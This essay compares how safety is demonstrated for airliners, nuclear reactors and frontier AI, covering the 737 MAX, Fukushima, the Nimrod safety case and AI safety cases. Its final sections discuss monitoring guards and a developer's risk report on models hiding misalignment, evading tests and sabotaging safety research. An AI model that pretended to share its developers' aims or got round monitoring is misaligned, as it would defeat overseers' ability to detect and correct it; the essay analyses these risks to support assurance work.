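Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators don't really rely on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed, much as an army judges its rifles by counting past failures. Once satisfied that the changes in a new aircraft will do no harm, they expect it to be about as reliable as its predecessors.

Past performance is good evidence of airliners' safety only because they have a great deal of service experience and manufacturers change the design slowly enough for that experience to remain relevant. Downer calls this slow change "design stability". Lightweight composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace heavy mechanical linkages with electronic signals, would have saved airlines a lot of fuel. But manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used both for decades.

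A good record and a stable design are enough to predict reliability, but to achieve it the industry also had to learn from its accidents. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in the early 1950s. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the squarish windows and cracked the metal. De Havilland's pressure tests of the cabin had missed the weakness because engineers had first subjected the same test section to a much higher pressure, which inadvertently strengthened the metal around the openings. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

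Many lessons are more specific than this one, such as how metal fatigues around a particular pattern of rivets in damp, salty air. Engineers learn this only after a great many flights, and it is useful only while they keep using that pattern. Each of the three supports therefore depends on the others.

The FAA is more open about this than Downer suggests. Its guidance includes a flowchart for deciding how much analysis a system needs, and one of the questions is whether the system is similar to a previous design. If it is, the manufacturer can use the earlier system's service record as part of its case.

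A harder problem for Downer is how to tell a small change from a large one. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits much of the improvement in safety to the new technology in each generation of aircraft. Boeing's 787, which entered service in 2011, has a largely composite body, which many engineers considered a radical innovation. It had battery fires early on, but no fatal crash until 2025, according to Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*. Downer replies that composites were already familiar from military aircraft. That may be right, but if every successful innovation counts as modest, nothing could disprove the theory. The theory would be more convincing if someone rated the novelty of each design before it flew.

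### Concorde

Downer's main evidence that the method fails without design stability is Concorde, which from 1976 to 2003 carried passengers at more than twice the speed of other airliners. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. In July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of titanium that burst a tyre, and the resulting crash killed 113 people.

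This was Concorde's only fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 Concordes entered service. Downer puts their total at about 50,000 flights, against 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. Both figures seem to be wrong. Boeing's 2004 statistics give Concorde a rate of 11.36 losses per million flights, and since it had one loss, it must have made about 88,000 flights. The same calculation gives only about 100 million flights for the 737, even including those before 1976.

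Concorde's rate was still about seven times the average for all jets, which was 1.65 per million flights. But a single crash is weak evidence, because even if Concorde had been as safe as the average jet, it would have had about a 14% chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights.

Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that Concorde's tyres burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981. When the fatal accident happened, Concorde's operators had therefore known for about twenty years about the kind of fault that started it. This suggests that the operators learned too little from earlier failures and that the design was unusually new.

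### The 737 MAX

According to Downer, the Boeing 737 MAX should have been one of the safest new airliners ever built, because it was the latest version of a design from the 1960s. Boeing considered an entirely new aircraft in 2011, but Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, and putting larger engines on the 737 was quicker.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. According to Communications of the ACM, Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous model by pushing the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too far up. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one gave a false reading, the software would force the nose down again and again.

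On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed in the same way, killing 157.

Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as merely "major". It based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. US accident investigators later found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. A congressional committee learned that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic.

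Most airline pilots couldn't have prepared for the problem, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Pelican Crossing (2022) quotes Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner safely on the Hudson River, telling Congress that "we shouldn't expect pilots to have to compensate for flawed designs."

The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. It has too few specialists to do all the work of approving a design itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of it on the agency's behalf. It had delegated much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at each activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA officials responsible for judging the system's safety didn't know this.

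None of this contradicts Levy and Perl's claim about certified software, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. Engineers had written dangerous requirements, and DO-178C does not protect against that.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a long service record can mislead. Decades of 737 flights were good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but not about a new function that could move the horizontal stabilizer without a pilot's command. Boeing also had a reason to play down what was new, since the MAX was easier to sell if it seemed enough like the older model for airlines to avoid expensive simulator training.

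Learning from the first accident also took too long. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. With two crashes in roughly half a million flights, the MAX had a loss rate of about 4 per million flights, more than four times that of the 737s Boeing introduced in the 1980s.

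Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written after a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, attributes the crashes to avoidable design failings. He argues that no rule can fully define a "light modification", so the system relies on manufacturers that understand why caution matters and will pay for it. This is plausible, but it means that outsiders cannot tell from the certificate alone whether the design is stable. A regulator can ask for a list of every function that has changed and decline to count the earlier model's record as evidence about those functions.

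### What changed afterwards

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that limits what the FAA can delegate. The FAA now has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the certification of critical features.

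The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out another part of that law, on how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times. Under the guidance, manufacturers should check, with the help of pilots and specialists in human behaviour, that a crew would notice a failure and could deal with it in time. But the FAA still doesn't think anyone can put a probability on crew error. If the signs are recognisable and the task isn't too demanding, analysts may assume the crew will do the right thing.

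Other lessons took even longer to become rules. Until 2024, US rules allowed an airliner to fly with a hidden fault that would become catastrophic if one more thing failed. The FAA tightened this in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in response to accident investigators' recommendations dating back to 1999. An advisory group had agreed on common requirements by 2010, and Europe adopted them in January 2020.

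By the end of 2025, the MAX had made about 7 million more flights without another loss. At its original rate of 4 losses per million flights, it would have had about 28. Across all the jets in Boeing's statistics, the rate of fatal accidents over the last ten years was 60% lower than in the ten years before.

Even in aviation, the figures depend on what people count. Boeing lists three fatal accidents in 2025, with 67 deaths on board. It leaves out the Air India 787 crash in Ahmedabad, which killed 241 people on board, because an international panel had not yet decided how to classify it. The airlines' association IATA, which also includes propeller aircraft, counted 394 deaths on board, according to Avionews. Including the Air India crash raises the 2025 fatal accident rate for jets from about one in 11 million flights to about one in 8 million. Airliners are very safe on either figure,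 but similar decisions about what to count make a much larger difference to the record of reactors.

### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Reactor engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident. An analyst lists the events that could start one, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each event, the analyst draws a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works, and uses the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate the chance that it fails. Multiplying the chances along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of events. Adding the probabilities of all the branches in which the core melts gives the total risk of a meltdown.

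Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators has a 1-in-50 chance of failing to start, and if both fail there is a 1-in-10 chance that the staff can't restore power before the core overheats. If these failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown by this route is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500,000 a year. But suppose that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the outside power, disables both generators and keeps the staff from restoring power in time. The true risk is then about a hundred times the calculated one.

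On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. The designers had planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and a reassessment in 2002 had raised the figure only to 5.7 metres. Downer notes that the plant's safety assessments had relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of the generators.

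The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led a team that studied two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's summary compared the public's risk of death from a hundred reactors with the risk from meteorites. A government study in 1957 had examined the consequences of a major accident. According to Downer, Rasmussen's study ended such work because it seemed to prove that major accidents were too improbable to matter.

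In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed Rasmussen's method but was sure that he had greatly understated the uncertainty in his estimates. The group could not tell whether they were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Rasmussen had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to that accident. Drawing the tree can show engineers where a plant is weak even if the final total is unreliable.

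### What counts as an accident?

Downer cites two estimates of how often reactors have melted down: about once in 3,000 reactor-years, and between once in 1,300 and once in 3,600. These rates are roughly 6 to 15 times Rasmussen's.

The range is so wide because there have been so few accidents. By 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Four accidents in that time would give a rate of about one per 3,600 reactor-years, and eleven would give about one per 1,300. Someone could count four or eleven, depending on whether they treat Fukushima as one accident or three, and whether they include partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors.

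The same choices determine whether the record contradicts Rasmussen. At his rate, the expected number of accidents by 2011 was about 0.7. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one each gives three accidents, and the chance of at least that many was about 4%. Leaving out Chernobyl gives two, and the chance of at least two was about 16%, which is not very surprising.

### The case for reactors

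Nuclear engineers reply, with good reason, that a meltdown need not cause a public disaster, because they design reactors with several layers of protection, a principle they call defence in depth. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, and most reactors also have a strong containment building around the vessel. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment held, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby.

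There are good reasons to set Chernobyl apart from other reactors. In that Soviet design, the reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled away, whereas in most reactors it slows down. Chernobyl also had no full containment building. In other countries, engineers improved existing plants after each accident. American operators trained much more on simulators after Three Mile Island, and after Fukushima they stored portable pumps and generators where a flood would not reach them.

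The best argument for nuclear power is how few people it has killed for the energy it produces. The research group Our World in Data estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour from accidents and air pollution, compared with about 25 for coal. Reactors generate roughly 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, so at coal's rate they would kill about 64,000 people annually. A UN-backed study in 2005 estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. If so, it would take about 16 Chernobyls a year to make nuclear power as deadly as coal. Some estimates of Chernobyl's toll are several times higher, but even with four times as many deaths, nuclear power would be far less deadly than coal.

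People can know that nuclear power is safer than coal without knowing the rate of meltdowns to within a factor of ten. That comparison is the right one for choosing between power stations, but it helps little in deciding how near a city to build a reactor or how large an area to prepare for evacuation. Those decisions depend on how likely a severe accident is and how bad it could be. Downer argues that because nobody can know the probability, governments should study the consequences again and plan for them. At the time of the Fukushima accident, the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles.

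### Accidents that don't count

After Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those reactors were very different from others. Downer replies that anyone who dismisses an accident for this reason can't also cite the whole world's reactor-years as proof of safety, because if a design's accidents aren't evidence about other designs, its years without accidents aren't either.

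The rejoinder is correct but incomplete, because designs can be alike in some ways and not in others. Engineers who have removed the cause of an accident can reasonably expect fewer accidents, and can still learn from the years in which the other parts worked. But they shouldn't discount the accident entirely, since it also showed that the earlier analysis had missed something. Fukushima is harder to discount than Chernobyl, because the reactors that melted down at Fukushima had the same basic design as one of the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied.

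Reactor builders have sometimes kept to one design. France built 34 reactors to the same basic design, and none has melted down in about 1,400 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their meltdown risk is about 1 in 450 per reactor per year, so even a fleet this large has too few reactor-years to confirm a rate of 1 in 20,000. Reactors of the same design can also share faults. In 2022, cracks in the pipes of several similar French reactors led the operator to shut many of them for checks and repairs.

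Targets have meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion times it was needed. Twenty years earlier, the target for Sizewell B had been once in 10 million. Engineers had not become correspondingly better at showing that a system meets such a target.

No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima, which adds about 6,300 reactor-years to the record. If the rate were still one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would have been about 12%, compared with about 73% at Rasmussen's rate. The absence of meltdowns is therefore about six times as likely at the lower rate, which is fairly good evidence that reactors have become safer or that the earlier accidents were partly bad luck.

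This evidence mostly concerns older kinds of reactor. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and many developers want to cool theirs with gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water. Some of these designs should cool themselves without pumps or power, which is a good physical reason to expect fewer meltdowns. But they have little or no commercial record. If factories build hundreds of identical small reactors, the nuclear industry could begin to learn as aviation did, though only after the first ones have been running for years.

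### Which supports does frontier AI have?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, many of them about arms races and treaties. Comparing AI against Downer's three supports is more useful for judging its safety. Frontier AI has some of these supports to a much greater degree than others.

AI models have plenty of service experience. A popular one can answer more requests in a day than jets have made flights since 1959, so developers can learn quickly about faults that appear in ordinary use. They learn much less about harms that occur only in rare circumstances or require a skilled attacker.

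Frontier AI most clearly lacks **design stability**, because developers replace their models within months. Successive models often have similar structures and training, so an old model's record is some evidence about a new one. But nobody can list which behaviours have changed, whereas Boeing could have listed the functions it added to the 737. A new ability may matter as much as MCAS did, and the developer may not know it exists.

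Frontier AI developers have some of what they need to learn from failure. They can often change a model within days, whereas regulators took 20 months to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service. But they may not be able to find out why the model failed, and a repair to one model may not carry over to the next. Because any crash can frighten passengers away from the whole industry, aircraft manufacturers share what they know with official investigators, who publish their findings. No equivalent investigator has access to all of an AI company's records.

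Levy and Perl want AI regulators to adopt numerical targets like those in aviation. They point out that the main AI rules in Europe, China and the United States don't set an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, a public authority would set one for a particular use, and a statistical test would check whether a system meets it. This would give developers and critics a definite standard to debate. But the test only makes small random changes to known inputs and doesn't cover deliberate attacks. If Downer is right, the proposal would also copy the part of aviation that does least to make flying safe.

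To get the other part, a developer could keep one model unchanged for several years in a limited use where mistakes do little harm, and publish every serious failure and its cause. It would give up some of the benefits of newer models in the meantime, as aircraft manufacturers did when they waited decades to use composites.

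## What does a safety case add to the word of experts?

A developer whose technology lacks aviation's long record can still argue in writing that it is safe. An official who receives such a safety case still relies on experts, but can see which judgements they made and ask someone else to check them.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which had a serious reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. Other industries adopted them after their own disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) mentions the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. After Piper Alpha, Britain made it illegal to run an offshore installation unless the Health and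 Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case. The rule took full effect at the end of November 1995, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Under older rules, a company complied by doing what the regulator listed, which works best when installations are alike and change slowly. Peter Wilkinson, a former HSE regulator who worked on the offshore regime, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology, so each company had to explain why its own platform was safe. The same reasoning makes safety cases attractive for new technologies.

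*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the modern form of the safety case to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin had distinguished between a claim, the data behind it, and the reason for thinking that the data support it. Engineers call these the claim, the evidence and the argument.

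### A reactor that has to shut down

Suppose a company wants to convince an official that its reactor will stop when it should. Its experts could simply say that they are confident. In a safety case, they would have to start from a precise top claim: in this reactor, at normal power, the shutdown system will fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To shut the reactor down, the electronics must release the control rods, and the rods must then drop into the core. The company therefore makes two sub-claims:

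- The electronics fail to release the rods no more than once in 20,000 emergencies. As evidence, the company offers 60,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.
- Once released, the rods fail to drop in time no more than once in 20,000 emergencies. As evidence, it offers 60,000 test drops without a failure.

By the rule of three, each set of tests gives an upper bound of 1 in 20,000 on the chance of failure. Shutdown fails only if the electronics or the rods fail, so its chance of failure is at most the sum of the two bounds, or 1 in 10,000. This holds even if one cause could disable both.

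An inspector now asks about the channels used in the tests, which were all new. In service, radiation slowly bends the channels, and a rod might stick in a bent one. This possibility is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. The 60,000 drops through straight channels are poor evidence about a ten-year-old reactor, though the defeater doesn't show that the rods will stick. The sub-claim about the rods has lost its support, so the top claim has too, although the evidence about the electronics is as good as before.

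Engineers call this an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If a rod had already stuck in a similar reactor, that would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the claim is false.

The company could repeat the tests in bent channels. It could also limit its claim to the reactor's first few years, or promise to measure the channels regularly and shut the reactor down if they bend too far. A safety case applies only to the use and setting it states, and someone has to update the case as the system ages or its operators change it.

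### Where expert judgement comes back in

Someone still had to know that radiation bends channels. The safety case helped by showing where that knowledge mattered. If the company had reported only that its experts were confident, even a specialist in bent channels might not have known what to ask.

Other parts of the case depend on expert judgement. Engineers have to decide whether the simulated emergencies are realistic and whether anything besides the electronics and the rods could prevent a shutdown. They can't decide alone whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable, because that is partly a value judgement.

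Experts are hardest to check when they say that their list of dangers is complete. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin pump whose developers have listed three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Even if they dealt perfectly with all three, the pump could still harm a patient in some other way. His method therefore requires developers to stop after each layer of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong.

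### How confident should a reader be?

A reader of a safety case has to judge both how safe the system is and how likely the case is to be right. One cautious method is to add up the doubts. If an assessor has a 3% doubt about the electronics, a 4% doubt about the rods and a 1% doubt about whether the company has considered every part of the system, the doubt about the top claim is at most 8%.

Adding up the doubts works less well for big cases. With a hundred steps and a 1% doubt about each, the total is 100%, so the method gives no assurance. Even if the doubts were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical software, have argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

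*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write and judge safety cases. The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The sum in the reactor example meets this standard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also distinguishes what someone has measured from what an official needs to know. The company measured 60,000 successful drops, but the official needs to know how rods will behave in service. To infer the second from the first, the company needs a theory of why the tests resemble service. The inspector's question about the channels was an objection to that theory.

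Bloomfield and Rushby also weigh evidence much as the likelihood ratio does, by asking whether it would support the opposite claim just as well.

Assessors then search for defeaters, and must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a later reader with the same doubt can find the answer. Critics can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. The search ends when nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what the people involved can think of. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb might have thought that their prediction met it.

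A second line of argument can protect against a flaw that nobody has found in the first, unless both share it. For example, the reactor company could supplement its simulated emergencies with a mathematical analysis of the shutdown program. But if both rely on the same list of conditions in which the reactor should shut down, a mistake in that list would undermine both.

Where possible, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an argument that rules the danger out. For instance, a civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely.

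### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded soon after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the aircraft that had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to complete, according to the official inquiry, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

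Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He thought fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* explains that engineers had created this danger in stages, fitting the first hot duct in about 1969, adding another hot-air system in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

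BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but didn't assess it properly. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

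The people who knew the aircraft best had no part in writing the safety case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it and that very few there even knew of it.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a form-filling exercise. That record was weak statistical evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind would still have been consistent with a risk of up to 10% a year across the fleet. The aircraft had also lacked its permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time.

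Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but any engineer would have recognised the danger, and it was already on the list. Anyone who opened BAE's reports could have seen that the work was unfinished, but the independent adviser didn't open them. The completion of the safety case was therefore almost no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

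Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter, written by the armed forces with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and called "risk cases". The British military rejected that idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. However, its current manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to illustrate common mistakes.

### Does arguing for safety hide the danger?

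Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who tested N-version programming with John Knight, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. The bias gets worse if they write the safety case after the design is finished, when any serious problem would be expensive to fix. A regulator who reads only their argument may start to think as they do.

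Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a risk but says that a strong regulator is the remedy, and that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. Wilkinson also agrees with Leveson that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but says that fixed rules face the same difficulty, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had compared safety cases with the US nuclear submarine programme's approach. Wilkinson replies that one navy with a few classes of submarine can work from detailed rules, whereas many companies run offshore platforms, and most platforms are unique.

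HSE's records from the early years of the offshore regime suggest that its assessors challenged the safety cases they read. By the end of March 1995, they had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept a case, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, companies installed new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes, among other changes.

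Other defenders doubt that safety cases make the bias worse. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that they sometimes do, since Boeing assumed without proper testing that pilots would cope if its new software activated by mistake. But Boeing was working under the ordinary rules for airliners, so the example also supports Ladkin's wider point that the bias isn't peculiar to safety cases.

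Writers of safety cases can't rely on good intentions to avoid confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of it. Hawkins, and Bloomfield and Rushby, respond by making the search for defeaters part of the work. This should help, but the search will be weak if the people doing it want the case to succeed. A separate team that gets credit for finding flaws in the argument would have more reason to look hard.

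### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The most detailed early figures come from HSE's study of 13 offshore installations. Their combined expected deaths fell by about 70%, from four a year before the improvements planned in their safety cases to 1.19 afterwards. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

This is encouraging, but the figures came from risk estimates in the safety cases themselves rather than from counts of deaths, and some of the work had not yet been done. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, since companies had made many changes after Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies in a related survey, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to the public inquiry into the disaster. HSE estimated that complying had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by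 the end of 1995.

In the same study, 72% of about 1,100 offshore workers said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. Their confidence doesn't show that the platforms were safer, because the Nimrod's safety case also made people more confident, even though the aircraft was unsafe.

Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the North Sea figures don't support her claim. He also quotes a 2003 review for HSE, which found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But Wilkinson admits that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate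 the effect of safety cases.

Habli and colleagues work on safety cases at York and have an interest in the method, but they agree that the evidence for its value is poor. It comes mostly from interviews and accounts of individual projects, and researchers have hardly studied whether companies would do better to spend the money on other safety work. Habli and colleagues add that the evidence for most safety activities is also poor. Someone who favours safety cases for a new technology therefore has to rely mainly on the reasons for expecting them to work.

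### Carrying the method to frontier AI

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers of frontier AI write safety cases, though they acknowledged that it was unclear what these would look like. They discussed several kinds of argument, including direct estimates of the risk and "inability" arguments that a model isn't capable of causing the harm. An inability argument doesn't require knowing what the model would choose to do, but it stops working once a later model gains the ability.

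Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work since then uses the name "safety case" without enough of the method, and mostly checks whether a finished model misbehaves in tests. To argue that an engine is safe, aircraft engineers present test results and also explain the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the danger. A comparable case for an AI model would cover the choice of training data, the later training and the monitoring after release, and would continue until the developer retired the model.

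They also found missing steps. One published template goes from the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The equivalent in the reactor example would be listing 60,000 successful drops without explaining why the test channels resembled those in service, which would leave a reader no obvious place to object.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth saving. Feakins and colleagues discuss one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That may be true of a good one, but Greenblatt's worry is close to Leveson's, and the Nimrod safety case gives it some support.

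**Known failure modes** are the first thing that AI developers lack. Engineers know many of the ways a valve can fail, but developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Feakins and colleagues sketch a case for the claim that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. They cover the dangers that the model will only pretend to share its developers' aims and that it will help people make weapons of mass destruction. They intend this as an illustration, but even a flawless argument about those two dangers wouldn't establish the claim, because the system could cause a catastrophe in other ways, just as the insulin pump might have more than three hazards.

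A frontier model also has no clear limits on its use. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the FAA certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a weapons laboratory, and its developer can't analyse the hazards of every use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying a representative range of uses in detail and leaving much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build products on the model. But those companies may not control the model. Lee and colleagues warn that its supplier may update it without notice, and the safety case would then describe a system that no longer exists.

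In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose adding "contextual doubt" to the kinds of doubt that assessors already record, to cover mistaken assumptions about where and how people will use a system. Researchers at York, including Habli and Hawkins, take a broader approach in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. They start from the whole system in which people use a model, and consider safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy. This approach is more useful to a hospital that knows what it will use a model for than to a developer about to release one to the public.

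Developers and regulators also haven't agreed on what to measure. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems have no stable set of right answers to test against, so developers often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it would replace. This argument can work for a familiar job. In the group's case study of a government system for evaluating tenders, officials can compare the results with existing practice. The argument works less well for a new ability, which has no earlier version to compare it with. Even when there is an older system, nobody may ever have checked whether it was safe.

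Feakins and colleagues add that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who should decide. Developers already run many tests, but Bloomfield and Rushby think these give very little confidence without a theory connecting test results to behaviour in use.

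They suggest that developers avoid part of the problem by adding a guard, a simpler component that checks what the AI does and blocks anything outside set limits. If an AI model chose the doses for an insulin pump, a short program could refuse any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could then write an ordinary safety case against dangerous overdoses without understanding the model, as long as the maximum was right for the patient. A guard works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Nobody has a simple check for whether a page of chemistry advice would help a poisoner, so a guard against that would probably have to be another AI model, which would need its own safety case.

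## How is the safety of frontier AI models argued and checked today?

Developers of frontier AI can release a model without anyone having to accept a safety case first. Instead, they publish a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic also writes a risk report every few months, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Together, the two documents come fairly close to a safety case, so an outsider can ask which steps in the argument are weak.

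### From the claim to the evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The card's most important claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended, is "low". Most of the argument for this is in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which the card updates for the new model.

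Anthropic divides its safety argument into eight claims. An important one is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to test and watch them. Anthropic has not found severe hidden misalignment in its models, but this is good evidence that there is none only if its searches had a high chance of exposing it. If models can hide more than Anthropic thinks, several of the other claims weaken too, because they also rely on Anthropic not having found problems.

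Another of the eight is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. It lists eight such ways, from sabotaging safety research to undermining decisions in major governments. Its evidence that the list is long enough is largely that it has looked hard and thought of nothing else as serious. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but using its review to support the claim that models like Claude can't hide things partly assumes that the claim is true.

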